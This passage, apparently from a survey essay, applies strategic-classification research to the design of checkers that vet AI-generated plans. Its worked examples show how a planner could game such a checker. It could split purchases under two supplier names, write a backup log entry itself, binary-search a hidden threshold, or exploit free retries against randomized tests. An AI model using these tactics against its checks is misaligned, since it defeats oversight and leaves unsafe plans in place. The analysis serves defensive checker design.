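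| 7.5 | 15% unsafe accepted | 5% safe rejected | 15% safe rejected |
| 8.7 | 3% unsafe accepted | 17% safe rejected | 27% safe rejected |

The last row is roughly the best choice if accepting an unsafe plan is ten times as bad as rejecting a safe one. Its worst loss is about 0.3 per plan, compared with 1.5 for a threshold of 7.5 and 0.5 for rejecting everything. So being strict makes more sense for a plan checker than in Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's analysis, which counts both errors equally. However, if $k$ is really 2, the check rejects more than half of the safe plans.

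With many features, the designer can't find the answer by hand. The error rate jumps as $\beta$ changes, so Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld replace it with a smoother loss that is never smaller:

$$\max\{0,\ 1-y(\beta^\top x+u_*\lVert\beta\rVert_*)\}$$

Here $y$ is $+1$ for subjects who deserve acceptance and $-1$ for the rest, and $\lVert\beta\rVert_*$ is the dual norm for the cost in question. They add a penalty proportional to the same norm, which makes the loss convex, so a method that improves $\beta$ in small steps can't get stuck at a poor solution.

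The algorithm then repeats two steps. It finds the cost in $\mathcal{C}$ that gives the current classifier the highest loss, then adjusts $\beta$ to reduce the loss under that cost. The first step is quick because the cost affects the loss only through the most a subject can add to its score. The algorithm only has to sort the training examples and check the values of that maximum where the loss changes slope. After $T$ repetitions, the classifier's worst-case loss exceeds the best achievable one by at most an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$, plus an error from having limited data. A second algorithm, for data that arrives in small batches, has the same rate up to logarithmic factors.

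This guarantee applies to the smoother loss, so the resulting classifier may not have the lowest worst-case error rate. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld ran no experiments, so their paper doesn't show how much accuracy the method would lose on real data.

The guarantee still holds if the cost changes after release, as long as it stays inside $\mathcal{C}$. If the true cost is outside $\mathcal{C}$, there is no guarantee, although the paper conjectures that performance would decline gradually. Widening $\mathcal{C}$ weakens the guarantee. If $k$ could be as low as 0.25, the best threshold in the worked example is 9.5 and the worst-case error is 35%. If $k$ could be as low as 0.2, no threshold has a lower worst-case error than rejecting everything.

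For a plan checker, the low end of the range of gaming costs is the hardest part to establish. Before release, a designer could have a planner game the checker and record how much it gives up to do so. But that amount is only an upper bound on the cost of gaming, since a better planner might give up less.

### Learning the cost from repeated rounds

A designer who can change the classifier as subjects arrive can learn from their responses. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (Dong, Roth and colleagues, 2017) considers a learner who publishes a new classifier in each of $n$ rounds. One subject arrives per round, and only subjects who should be rejected alter their features. The learner sees the features after any alteration, and then the true label, but never the original features or the cost of altering them.

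They measure success by Stackelberg regret. This is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single classifier chosen in hindsight:

$$\sum_{t} L_t(\beta_t)-\min_{\beta}\sum_{t} L_t(\beta)$$

Here $\beta_t$ is the classifier that the learner published in round $t$, and $L_t(\beta)$ is the loss from publishing $\beta$ in that round, after the subject responds. The comparison is fair because it accounts for how subjects would have responded to a different classifier. The learner can't calculate those responses, which *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) identifies as a main obstacle to learning in repeated rounds. Dong and colleagues get around this by publishing a slightly randomised version of the current classifier in each round and using the resulting loss to estimate which direction of change would lower the loss.

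With $d$ features and a constant share of subjects gaming, the regret over $n$ rounds is at most of order $\sqrt{d}\,n^{3/4}$. The bound on the average excess loss per round therefore falls in proportion to $n^{-1/4}$, and halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. If nobody games, the regret is of order $\sqrt{n}$, and halving the average takes four times as many.

A bound on the total puts little limit on the loss in any one round, and the learner knows least in the early rounds. A spam filter's early mistakes let through some unwanted mail, but a plan checker has to find out whether each plan was really safe, and if an expert can't tell by reading it, somebody has to run it. Early failures are tolerable if the plans run in a simulator or if people can undo their effects. But simulators have errors, and a check that guards irreversible actions can't learn by running plans for real.

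Some of these failures are unavoidable even when the learner knows exactly what subjects can do. Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2024), in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, represent the possible alterations as a graph, with a node for each set of features and an edge wherever a subject can change one set into the other. Let $\Delta$ be the largest number of edges at any node. They prove that a learner that doesn't randomise can be forced to make at least $\Delta-1$ mistakes, even when some classifier would make none. The standard method of halving the number of remaining candidate classifiers after each mistake works well when nobody games, but here it can be wrong in every round.

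Suppose a safe basic draft can be rewritten in any of ten formats, and a plan that starts in one of those formats can be rewritten only as the basic draft. Plans that start in nine of the formats are unsafe, and the designer doesn't know which format is the safe one. If the checker accepts nothing, it wrongly rejects the basic draft and the designer learns nothing. If it accepts the basic draft, an unsafe plan in any of the nine formats can be rewritten as that draft and pass. If it accepts only format 3, the next plan may be an unsafe one in format 3. Each mistake rules out at most one format, so the designer may make nine mistakes before finding the right rule.

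### Gaming costs that depend on past decisions

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld allow the cost to be unknown but assume the classifier doesn't affect it. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh, 2026) models a cost that depends on the classifier. One year's admissions rule, for example, can change the cost of gaming the next year's. When American colleges stopped requiring test scores during the pandemic, demand for test preparation fell, and applicants spent more on essay coaching and other activities.

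The model has two stages. A college knows the current gaming cost and chooses a first classifier, which determines a set of possible costs for the following year. The college then sees the new cost and chooses a second classifier. It chooses the first classifier to minimise its current loss plus the worst loss it could face the following year, assuming it chooses the best second classifier for the new cost.

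The experiment simulated 10,000 applicants using published figures on SAT scores and extracurricular activities, and compared this method with one that ignores the effect on later costs. The losses below are average errors per 100 applicants.

| | First year | Second year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allows for the effect on costs | 26.80 | 7.43 | 34.23 |
| Ignores it | 25.92 | 23.74 | 49.66 |

The far-sighted college accepts slightly more errors in the first year in return for a rule that raises the cost of gaming in the second. Over both years, the average number of unqualified applicants who altered their features fell from 41 to 16. Alhanouti and colleagues chose the equations that link the first rule to later costs, so the experiment shows that the effect could be large if costs behave this way, but not that they do.

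This work does not concern AI planners, but a planner that keeps what it learns from past attempts will probably find gaming easier with practice. With a fixed checker, the designer has no second stage in which to change the threshold. Suppose $k$ starts at 1 and falls to 0.5 over a year. A threshold of 7 makes no errors at first but wrongly accepts 20% of plans by the end. A threshold of 8 has the lowest worst-case error rate. It wrongly rejects 10% of plans at the start, makes no errors when $k$ reaches about 0.67, and wrongly accepts 10% by the end. Someone who tested it only in its early months would conclude that it was too strict.

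When choosing a first rule, the designer can still consider how hard it will be to game later. A check should last longer if the planner has to give something up on every plan to pass it, as it does when it orders fewer parts, than if it only has to find a gap once. The designer also affects how fast the planner learns. Soteria's diagnoses, for instance, help an honest planner repair its plan but could equally help a dishonest one learn what the verifier misses.

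### Which of these costs could describe a planner

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's costs suit plans that differ by degree, such as a robot's path, a budget or a delivery time. The extra energy a robot uses, for example, grows smoothly as its path moves further from the best one. If the developer trained the planner with an explicit penalty on length or computation, the designer may know the cost fairly well.

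Costs based on distance fit less well when the planner can add or remove whole steps. Such a cost is the same in both directions, but adding a confirmation step takes time and removing one saves time. The separable costs of Hardt and colleagues can differ by direction, but they have the problem with trade-offs that Sundaram and colleagues found.

The most serious misfit is with gaps in the checker's world model. Splitting an order between two names for the same supplier takes the planner almost no effort, so the corresponding entry in $\Sigma$ is close to zero. As that entry approaches zero, the amount the planner can add to its score grows without limit, unless the classifier gives the feature no weight. A checker that limits spending per supplier can't ignore suppliers' names, so the designer has to correct the world model instead. The minimax method doesn't help with a gap the designer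 hasn't thought of, because the cost of exploiting that gap would be outside $\mathcal{C}$.

Dong and colleagues face the same limit. In their model, subjects gain from every increase in their score, whether or not it changes the decision, which is closer to a planner trained on a checker's numerical score than to one that only needs to pass. They show that if some change that raises the score is free, the subject has no best response, because it can always gain by going further. If cost is proportional to distance, subjects either stay put or move without limit, depending on the size of the classifier's weights. Their guarantee therefore requires each further step to cost more than the last, but for a planner that has found a trick it can repeat, each further step may cost less.

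Ahmadi and colleagues' graphs suit plans made of separate steps better, since the designer only has to list the rewrites a planner can make. Their algorithm still works if the list includes rewrites that turn out to be impossible. But the number of mistakes it might make grows in proportion to $\Delta$, the largest number of neighbours any plan has in the graph. A plan with 20 steps and ten possible substitutes for each has 200 neighbours if the planner can change one step, and another 19,000 if it can change two.

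## When the cheapest way to pass a test is to cheat

The models so far treat almost every alteration as gaming. But some alterations, such as adding the missing flight check to the airline plan, make the plan safe. A designer wants the planner to make such changes, and whether it does depends on what other changes would pass the checker and how much effort they would take.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, give the example of a student who has a fixed number of hours to spend. Studying raises both her exam score and her homework score, cheating raises only the exam score, and copying answers from the internet raises only the homework score. The teacher announces in advance how the final grade will depend on the two scores, but can't see how the student earned them. The student then spends her hours in the way that earns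 the best grade. Like Jury, the teacher is a Stackelberg leader, but the teacher's goal is to get the student to study rather than to sort good students from bad ones.

### How much an hour of cheating is worth

Suppose an hour of study adds one point to each score, an hour of cheating adds $a$ points to the exam, and an hour of copying adds $b$ points to the homework. If the exam counts for a share $w$ of the grade, an hour of study adds one point to the grade, an hour of cheating adds $wa$ and an hour of copying adds $(1-w)b$. The student has no reason to prefer a shortcut if

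$$w\le \tfrac1a \quad\text{and}\quad 1-w\le\tfrac1b$$

The teacher can find a $w$ that meets both conditions only if $1/a+1/b\ge 1$. The table shows how many points each activity adds to the grade per hour.

| Exam's share of the grade | Study | Cheat or copy, $a=b=1.5$ | Cheat or copy, $a=b=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 | 0.38 or 1.13 | 0.75 or 2.25 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.75 or 0.75 | 1.5 or 1.5 |
| 75% | 1 | 1.13 or 0.38 | 2.25 or 0.75 |

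With $a=b=1.5$, each shortcut raises its own score faster than studying does, so a teacher who graded only the exam would encourage cheating. If the teacher weights the two scores equally, the student does better by studying, because studying raises both. With $a=b=3$, she can match an hour of study with 20 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying, and use the remaining 20 minutes to raise her scores further, so no weighting makes studying worthwhile.

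The range of weights that work can be narrow. If cheating adds 4 points an hour and copying adds 1.25, the condition holds, but the student will study only if the exam counts for between 20% and 25% of the grade.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove this for any number of activities and scores. Let $\alpha_{ki}$ be the amount that an hour of activity $k$ contributes to score $i$, and let $j$ be the activity the evaluator wants. They define

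$$\kappa_j=\min_{y\ge 0}\ \sum_k y_k\quad\text{such that}\quad \sum_k \alpha_{ki}\,y_k\ \ge\ \alpha_{ji}\ \text{ for every score } i$$

$\kappa_j$ is the smallest number of hours, spent on any mix of activities, that does at least as well as one hour of $j$ on every score. It is never more than 1, because the mix can be an hour of $j$ itself. If $\kappa_j<1$, the student spends no time on $j$ under any rule that rewards higher scores. If $\kappa_j=1$, some weighted sum of the scores will get her to spend all her time on it. So if no weighted sum works, a more elaborate formula won't either. The proof allows for diminishing returns to effort, which change the weights the evaluator needs but not whether suitable weights exist.

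The theorem doesn't cover a rule that marks down suspiciously good scores, since that rule doesn't always reward higher scores. Such a rule probably wouldn't help in the classroom, because the student could cheat just enough to get the same scores as an honest student and do no further work.

### Pass marks

A plan checker usually passes or fails a plan, and Kleinberg and Raghavan leave open which rule is best for pass-or-fail decisions. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) studies pass-or-fail tests whose subjects want a reasonably high chance of passing and may not fully understand the test.

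Suppose the student in the classroom example needs 10 points on each score. She can study for 10 hours or spend $10/a+10/b$ hours cheating and copying, so studying takes no longer if $1/a+1/b\ge1$. The teacher can require 10 points on each score without knowing $a$ or $b$. This is encouraging for plan checkers, which often require a plan to meet every condition separately.

However, the pass marks have to be in the same proportion as the scores that honest work produces. If the student needs 10 points on the exam but only 5 on the homework, she studies for 5 hours and then cheats to get the remaining exam points.

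Weighting scores equally can also encourage cheating. Kleinberg and Raghavan describe a case in which an evaluator wants two kinds of honest work. Suppose an hour on essays adds 3 points to the essay score, an hour on problems adds 3 points to the problem score, and an hour on a shortcut adds 2 points to both. If only essays count, an hour on essays adds 3 points to the grade and an hour on the shortcut adds 2. If both scores count equally, an hour of either kind of honest work adds 1.5 points to the grade and an hour on the shortcut still adds 2. The teacher can therefore get the student to do either kind of honest work but not both. Similarly, a checker that averages several safety scores could encourage more gaming than one that uses a single score, if one trick raises them all.

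### Which features produce the outcome

The teacher knows that students learn by studying and not by copying. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, argue that anyone who designs incentives for improvement needs causal knowledge of this kind. Their example is a software company that favours applicants who have contributed to open-source projects. The company's records could look the same whether contributing makes people better engineers or good engineers only tend to contribute more. The rule encourages applicants to improve in the first case, but in the second they will spend time on contributions without improving.

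Miller and colleagues define the improvement that a classifier $f$ causes as

$$I(f)=\mathbb{E}[\,Y\text{ after people respond to }f\,]-\mathbb{E}[\,Y\,]$$

where $Y$ is the true quality that the classifier is meant to predict. If $I(f)$ is positive, the classifier encourages improvement, and otherwise it encourages gaming.

Their main theorem concerns a hypothetical procedure that takes any set of records and any cost function, and either returns a classifier with positive $I(f)$ or correctly reports that none exists. Suppose a researcher knows that two variables, A and B, are directly linked, but not which causes which. She runs the procedure to look for a classifier that raises B, with costs that let people change only A. If it returns one, A causes B, and if it reports that none exists, B causes A. She can find the direction of every link this way, one call at a time. The proof assumes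 that every cause can be changed in some way that raises its effect on average. Since records alone generally can't show the direction of a link, a procedure like this also needs causal knowledge.

Miller and colleagues say that this isn't strictly a hardness result, because people do infer causes, for example by running experiments. The designer of a plan checker may find it easier to infer causes than a company does. With a good simulator, the designer can change one feature of a plan, run both versions and see whether the outcome changes, though errors in the simulator can make the answer wrong.

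Rewarding a feature that does not cause quality can still improve quality, so a checker need not always be limited to features that cause safety. Miller and colleagues give an example in which quality depends on a feature $X$, while the classifier rewards $Z$, which is only a symptom of quality. If changing $X$ and $Z$ together costs less than changing $Z$ alone, people raise both and quality goes up, much as exam scores can get students to study even though they are only symptoms of learning. With one choice of costs that fits their formula, each person raises $X$ by 0.5, and quality rises by 0.5 on average. If the interaction between the two costs has the opposite sign, the same classifier lowers quality by 0.5.

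Suppose a planner has to back up a database before deleting old records, and the checker looks for a log entry confirming the backup. The entry itself doesn't make the data safer, but if only the storage system can write to the log, the planner's easiest way to get the entry is to make the backup. If the planner can write to the log itself, it can pass the check without making a backup.

### When an altered input really is better

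Several recent papers model subjects whose changes to their features can be real improvements. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers that compare a weighted sum of features with a cut-off. One main assumption is that the probability that someone deserves acceptance depends on a weighted sum of their features and never falls as that sum rises. The other is that raising each feature has a fixed cost per unit, and lowering one is free. Under these assumptions, a subject who responds to the classifier raises only the feature that adds most to the score per unit of cost, and stops at the cut-off.

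They score a classifier against the subject's true label after the change, which also suits a plan checker. They prove that the number of examples needed to learn a nearly optimal classifier grows roughly in proportion to the number of features, provided the designer knows how the probability of deserving acceptance depends on the features. If the designer only has an estimate of this relation, the error bound worsens in proportion to the estimate's largest error.

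Another theorem compares two classifiers for a designer who can't learn this relation. One ignores all responses, and the other assumes that every response is gaming. Under the same assumptions, the second is at least as accurate as the first, even when the improvements are real.

In the earlier example, the checker scores plans from 0 to 10, and the planner loses 1 for each point it adds and gains 2 if the plan is accepted. Suppose each added point really improves the plan, so that any plan that reaches 5 is safe. With a threshold of 5, the planner repairs the unsafe drafts that scored between 3 and 5, which are 20% of all plans, and the checker correctly accepts them. With a threshold of 7, the planner leaves those drafts as they are, and the checker correctly rejects them. Neither threshold causes errors, but under the stricter one those drafts stay unsafe. If the added points are only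 cosmetic, only the threshold of 7 avoids errors. The stricter threshold is therefore safer for a designer who doesn't know which case applies.

Shrivastava and colleagues tested their method on four real datasets and one synthetic one, and it had the lowest error on four of the five. On a dataset of American incomes, its error was 6.4%, compared with 19.5% for a method that assumes all responses are gaming and 40.6% for an ordinary classifier. The researchers simulated people's responses, so the results show how well the method works when its assumptions about improvement are roughly right.

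The assumption least likely to hold for plan checkers is that the relation between features and quality stays the same after people change their features. In the school example, it implies that a child whose parents fill the attic with unread books becomes as promising as a child who grew up with that many. For the company that limits spending per supplier, it implies that two £7,000 orders to one supplier under different names are as safe as two £7,000 orders to different suppliers. Making this assumption means presupposing an answer to the causal question that Miller and colleagues raise.

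In *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, Alhanouti and Naghizadeh (2025) let people choose between manipulation, which costs less, and improvement, which tends to raise the score more. Gains are random in their model, but fixed gains illustrate the idea. Suppose acceptance is worth 1, manipulation costs 0.2 and adds 2 points, and improvement costs 0.5 and adds 4. Someone 1 point short of the threshold manipulates, and someone 3 points short improves. If the firm raises the threshold by 2 points, the first person has to improve to be accepted, and the second, now 5 points short, gives up. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh find that a firm that anticipates these responses sets a stricter threshold, which leads more unqualified people to improve.

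A stricter threshold encourages a planner to improve its plans only if improvement can raise their scores more than gaming can. Where the checker's world model has a gap, gaming takes less effort and may also raise scores more. If it does, a stricter threshold gives the planner no reason to improve.

### Tests that get harder

If gaming takes less effort than improving and both raise the score equally, someone who faces a single test never improves. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) examines whether a series of tests can change this. A person who passes moves up a level and earns more, a person who fails moves down, and a person with an inconclusive result stays at the same level. Part of the score increase from improving carries over to the next test, but none of the increase from gaming does.

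Let $c^+$ and $c^-$ be the effort needed to add one point by improvement and by gaming, $\gamma$ the share of a person's ability that lasts until the next test, and $\beta$ the weight they give to the next round relative to this one. A point of improvement takes $c^+$ now but saves $\gamma c^+$ next time, so its net effort is $(1-\beta\gamma)c^+$. Huang and colleagues prove that if this is more than $c^-$, nobody improves, wherever the designer sets the thresholds. With $\beta=\gamma=0.9$, this result applies only when improvement takes more than about five times as much effort as gaming.

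They solve the case of a single repeated test in detail. If the threshold is moderately low, people within reach of it improve and the rest do nothing. If it is higher, those close to it improve, those further away cheat and those furthest away do nothing. If it is higher still, nobody improves. This is almost the opposite of Alhanouti and Naghizadeh's result, in which the people close to the threshold cheat. A strict threshold encourages improvement if improving can raise a score further than cheating can, but discourages it if the main advantage of improvement is that it lasts.

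Huang and colleagues also prove that, under conditions they call mild, a designer can choose a series of thresholds that leads people to any level of ability through honest effort alone. In this model, reaching a higher level also directly raises a person's ability, as when a teacher gives more attention to a student who did well on the last exam. This boost seems to matter, because in a related model without it, they find a ceiling on the ability that tests can encourage. There, ability fades in proportion to its level, so it takes more and more effort to maintain.

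That second model compares people who never game with people who never improve. If the steps between tests are small enough, the honest ones do better in the long run, but the condition fails if gaming has a much lower cost than improvement or the rewards are very large. In the main simulations, the cost per point was 0.75 for gaming and 0.80 for improvement, so honest subjects were at only a small disadvantage. The tests were less accurate when subjects improved only occasionally, because their real gains took them to higher levels, where they then cheated.

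A designer could copy this arrangement for an AI agent by granting permissions in stages, such as small purchases first and larger ones after a good record. But the argument for honesty depends on gaming having to start afresh at each test, and a planner that remembers a trick can reuse it. If the benefits of gaming lasted as long as those of improvement, the effort required for each would shrink by the same factor $1-\beta\gamma$, and the planner would go back to choosing whichever took less effort at the start.

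### What would count as a new signal

Kleinberg and Raghavan don't discuss plan checkers, but their condition carries over fairly directly. The scores correspond to the signals the checker uses, and studying corresponds to the work of making a plan safe. If some mix of low-effort alterations produces the same signals as a safe plan, the checker needs a new signal to make the planner do that work, because no reweighting of the existing signals will.

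The new signal can help even if it is easy to fake. Suppose the teacher in the $a=b=3$ case adds an oral exam. An hour of study adds one point to the oral score, and an hour of memorising stock answers adds three. To match an hour of study, the student now needs 20 minutes for each of three separate tricks, which is a full hour, so the teacher can get her to study. But if the trick that raises her exam score raises her oral score by the same amount, matching an hour of study still takes her only 40 minutes, so the oral exam doesn't help. A useful signal therefore has to rise when the planner does the honest work and take separate effort to fake.

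For the company with the £10,000 limit, one such signal would be each supplier's owner, taken from a public register that the planner can't easily change. For the database backup, the signal might be the number and total size of the files, reported by the storage system, or the result of restoring a few of them. A planner that backed up an empty folder would pass a check for a backup step and a log entry, but fail a check of either signal.

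Some additions to the checker probably don't provide new signals, even though they appear to. The planner can write an explanation of why its plan is safe with almost no effort, even when the plan is unsafe. A second model that reads the same plan text helps only if the wording that fools the first model doesn't also fool it. More labelled plans help the designer choose better weights for the existing signals, but that doesn't help when no weights work. A trial run in a sandbox does produce new signals, as long as the planner can't write a plan that behaves differently there.

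Adding a signal can't lower $\kappa_j$, because the mix of tricks has to match one more score, and finding a new trick can't raise it. Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that the evaluator knows every activity and how it affects the scores. The designer of a fixed checker won't know every trick, and can't add signals after release as the planner finds new tricks.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that AI agents with many tools need far more evaluation signals than designers will supply. In their model, an agent divides limited effort among many aspects of quality, the evaluator measures only some of them, and the agent cares partly about the measured score and partly about the designer's real goal. They prove that the agent puts less effort into unmeasured aspects than the designer would like. They assume that each tool adds at least one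 aspect of quality and that some share of the pairs of tools adds another, such as whether one tool's output is a suitable input for the other. If a fifth of the pairs matter, 10 tools have at least 19 aspects to check and 100 tools have at least 1,090. Unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the square of the number of tools, the share of aspects evaluated falls towards zero.

The argument assumes that each aspect adds separately to the work of evaluation, but a general rule can cover many pairs of tools at once, as Soteria's policy rules do. Wang and Huang's further claim that the distortion grows without limit doesn't follow from their proof. Suppose all aspects matter equally, effort has square-root returns, and the agent gives equal weight to the score and the real goal. If the evaluator measures 5 aspects out of 10, the designer loses about 5% of the achievable value. If the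 evaluator measures 5 out of 100, the loss is only about 2%, because most of the agent's effort goes into aspects that the score doesn't distort.

That reassurance assumes the agent cares about the real goal. A planner that responds only to the check would put no effort into anything the check doesn't measure. A designer who can add only a few more signals should therefore probably use them where an unsafe plan would do the most damage, even if other parts of the plan are easier to measure.

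## Secret and randomised checks, from loan scores to airport patrols

A designer who has no new signals to add can still make it harder for the planner to predict what will pass. The designer can keep the checker's rule secret, as credit bureaus do with their formulas, or leave part of each decision to chance, as a customs officer does by searching one car in ten at random. Both take little effort compared with gathering better evidence about each plan, but both can make a checker worse.

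### When secrecy costs the institution accuracy

*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies a lender that uses Hardt and colleagues' method to choose the classifier $f$ that works best against applicants who know it, but then keeps $f$ secret. Each applicant sees how the lender decided some other cases, such as friends' applications, uses them to build an estimate $\hat f$ of the rule, and chooses a best response to $\hat f$ instead of $f$.

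The price of opacity is the lender's error rate with the secret rule minus its error rate with the same rule published:

$$\mathrm{POP}=\Pr[h(x)\neq f(\Delta_{\hat f}(x))]-\Pr[h(x)\neq f(\Delta_f(x))]$$

If it is positive, the lender would have made fewer mistakes by publishing.

In the worked example with $k=1$, a threshold of 7 sorts plans perfectly if the planner knows it. Suppose the planner thinks the threshold is 6.8. It raises plans that start between 4.8 and 6.8 to 6.8 and leaves higher ones alone. The checker rejects everything below 7, so the safe plans that started between 5 and 7, which are 20% of all plans, now fail. The price of opacity is 20 percentage points, although the planner's estimate is wrong about only the 2% of plans that start between 6.8 and 7. If the planner thinks the threshold is 7.2, it raises plans more than necessary and gives up only on the safe plans that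 start between 5 and 5.2. The other safe plans pass, and the price is 2 points.

Small errors matter this much because subjects who alter their features stop as soon as they expect to pass, so many end up right at the boundary. Ghalme and colleagues call the subjects whose result changes under secrecy the enlargement set. They prove that secrecy raises the error rate whenever this set's share of the population is more than twice the published rule's error rate. Secrecy can correct only the mistakes the published rule makes, so in a set that large, most of the changes must be new mistakes.

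Secrecy can also help the designer. If the designer has made no allowance for gaming and set the threshold at 5, publishing it lets in the unsafe plans between 3 and 5. If the threshold is secret and the planner thinks it is 4.8, the planner raises those plans only to 4.8, and they all fail. Secrecy is therefore more likely to help a designer who has ignored gaming than one who has already raised the threshold to allow for it.

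Ghalme and colleagues first tested this on a single feature that follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Subjects above 0 deserve acceptance, and subjects can move up by at most 2. The price of opacity was about 0.5 when each subject saw only a few past decisions. It levelled off at about 0.3 once they saw 100, even though their estimates were nearly right by then. The best threshold is close to 2, so most deserving subjects, about 48% of the population, can pass only by moving up to it.

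They also used 20,222 loan applications from Prosper, an American peer-to-peer lending site, with the site's own risk scores as the true labels. An ordinary linear classifier was 84% accurate when nobody gamed it, and Hardt and colleagues' classifier was nearly as accurate against simulated applicants who knew its rule. When applicants had to estimate the rule from examples, the price of opacity was about 9 percentage points with few examples and about 4 points with 4,096. With few examples, the secret rule turned down roughly half of the creditworthy applicants whom a published rule would have approved. One simulated applicant would have got a loan with her true details. But the lender had refused all but one of her contacts, so she altered her application and was turned down.

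These results count both kinds of error equally, which makes secrecy look worse than it would for a plan checker. In this model, secrecy can turn an acceptance into a rejection but never the reverse, because a subject that passes without knowing the rule could have made the same change if it had known it. All the harm therefore comes from rejecting more safe plans. If a false acceptance is ten times as bad as a false rejection, the benefit of rejecting more unsafe plans may outweigh that harm.

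However, each accept or reject answer reveals something about a hidden rule. A planner that halves the remaining range with each try can find a threshold between 0 and 10 to within a tenth of a point in seven tries. In a real case, a German campaign collected data from the public to reconstruct the secret formula behind the SCHUFA credit score.

Ghalme and colleagues show that the usual learning guarantees hold again if the lender knows how applicants will estimate the rule, because it can then train against that estimate. A checker's designer might learn how a planner estimates a hidden check by running the planner against it before release, but the result would show only how well that planner guesses.

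### Telling the planner part of the rule

A designer can also reveal only part of the rule. A technology company might tell job candidates that the interview will cover lists and binary trees, and a lender might say that it ignores collateral. Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2024) model this in *Bayesian Strategic Classification*, where subjects share a belief about how likely each possible classifier is. The institution announces a set of classifiers that must include the real one, and the subjects rule out the rest. Each subject then makes the change with the highest chance of acceptance minus its cost.

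In one example, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2, subjects with at least 1.9 deserve acceptance, and acceptance is worth the effort of raising a score by one unit. The best published threshold is 2, but everyone above 1 moves up to it, so accuracy is only 55%. Now suppose the threshold is still 2 but is secret, and subjects think there is a 90% chance that it is 1.8 and a 10% chance that it is 2. For subjects already at 1.8 or above, moving up to 2 adds only 10 percentage points to their chance of acceptance. That is worth the effort only for those within 0.1 of 2, who are exactly the deserving ones. The rest stay below 2 and are rejected, so accuracy is 100%.

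The announcement in that example lists the two thresholds that subjects already had in mind, so saying nothing would have worked just as well. In a case with $k=0.25$, a partial announcement can beat both silence and full disclosure. The best published threshold is 10, which wrongly accepts 30% of plans. Suppose the planner thinks there is a 50% chance that the threshold is 10, a 30% chance that it is 4 and a 20% chance that the checker accepts everything.

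- If the designer says nothing, raising a plan from 4 or more to 10 adds 50% to its chance of passing, which is worth 1 to the planner. This pays only for plans above 6, so the safe plans between 5 and 6 fail, and the error is 10%.
- If the designer truthfully says that the checker doesn't accept everything, the chances become 62.5% and 37.5%. Raising a plan to 10 is now worth 1.25, which pays for every plan above 5. The unsafe plans never get past 5, and the error is zero.

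To do this, the designer has to know what the planner believes. Even then, Cohen and colleagues prove that finding the best announcement is NP-hard for arbitrary beliefs, although it is easy if subjects consider every threshold in a range equally likely. The gain also depends on the planner continuing to believe that the threshold might be 4. People who apply once and don't share their results can keep believing this, but a planner stops the first time the checker rejects a plan that scored between 4 and 10.

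### Choosing the test at random

Unlike secrecy, randomness can work even when the planner knows the rule. Suppose a checker has time to run only one of two tests on each plan. The privacy test catches plans that leak customer records, and the spending test catches plans that overspend. Leaking records is worth 3 to the planner and overspending is worth 1. The game is zero-sum, meaning the designer loses whatever the planner gains. The table shows the planner's average gain.

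| What the checker does | Planner leaks records | Planner overspends |
|---|---|---|
| Always runs the privacy test | 0 | 1 |
| Always runs the spending test | 3 | 0 |
| Runs the privacy test 75% of the time | 0.75 | 0.75 |

If the checker always runs the same test, the planner chooses whatever that test misses. The designer's best fixed choice is the privacy test, which leaves the planner a payoff of 1 from overspending. If the checker instead runs the privacy test 75% of the time and the planner can't see which test was drawn, leaking records succeeds 25% of the time and overspending succeeds 75% of the time. Either plan has an expected payoff of 0.75, so knowing the odds doesn't help the planner.

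Randomising also means the designer loses nothing by announcing the checker's odds first. A designer who saw each plan before choosing the test would concede nothing. But if the planner also randomises, leaking records a quarter of the time and overspending otherwise, a designer who knows only these odds concedes 0.75 on average with either test. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that announcing the odds first is no disadvantage in any zero-sum game with a finite number of moves, provided both sides can randomise.

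The designer has to hide only which test the random draw picks. If the planner finds out beforehand, it overspends 75% of the time and leaks records 25% of the time, gaining 1.5 on average. The designer would then do better by always running the privacy test.

Randomness helps more when the checker can cover more gaps. With ten gaps of equal value and time for one test, choosing the test at random lowers the planner's gain by only 10% on average. With time for nine tests, it lowers the gain by 90%, whereas if the choice of nine is predictable, the planner can use the tenth gap every time. Randomness doesn't help with a gap that no test covers, such as one in the world model that the designer doesn't know about.

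### Free retries

The figure of 0.75 assumes that the planner gets only one try. Suppose instead that it can resubmit without penalty, the checker draws a new test each time, and one passing plan is enough. The checker still catches each leak 75% of the time, but the chance that at least one of five tries gets through is $1-0.75^5$, or 76%, which raises the planner's expected gain to about 2.3. If the checker always ran the privacy test, it would catch all five, and the planner could gain only 1 by overspending.

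One free retry removes the benefit of randomness in this example. If the planner can submit twice and switch from one gap to the other, the designer can't keep the planner's gain below 1 with any odds that stay the same on both tries. Choosing the test at random only once for the whole task doesn't help either, because the planner can try to leak records first, learn from a rejection that the privacy test is running, and then overspend. At 75% odds, the planner gains 1.5 on average.

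Random checks therefore need a penalty for rejection to deter the planner. Suppose the planner loses 2 for each rejection, and the checker tests privacy 65% of the time and spending the other 35%. Trying to leak records has a 35% chance of gaining 3 and a 65% chance of losing 2, an average loss of 0.25. Trying to overspend has a 65% chance of gaining 1 and a 35% chance of losing 2, an average loss of 0.05. The planner does better by attempting neither, however many tries it gets. No penalty can achieve this if the checker always tests privacy, because it would never catch overspending.

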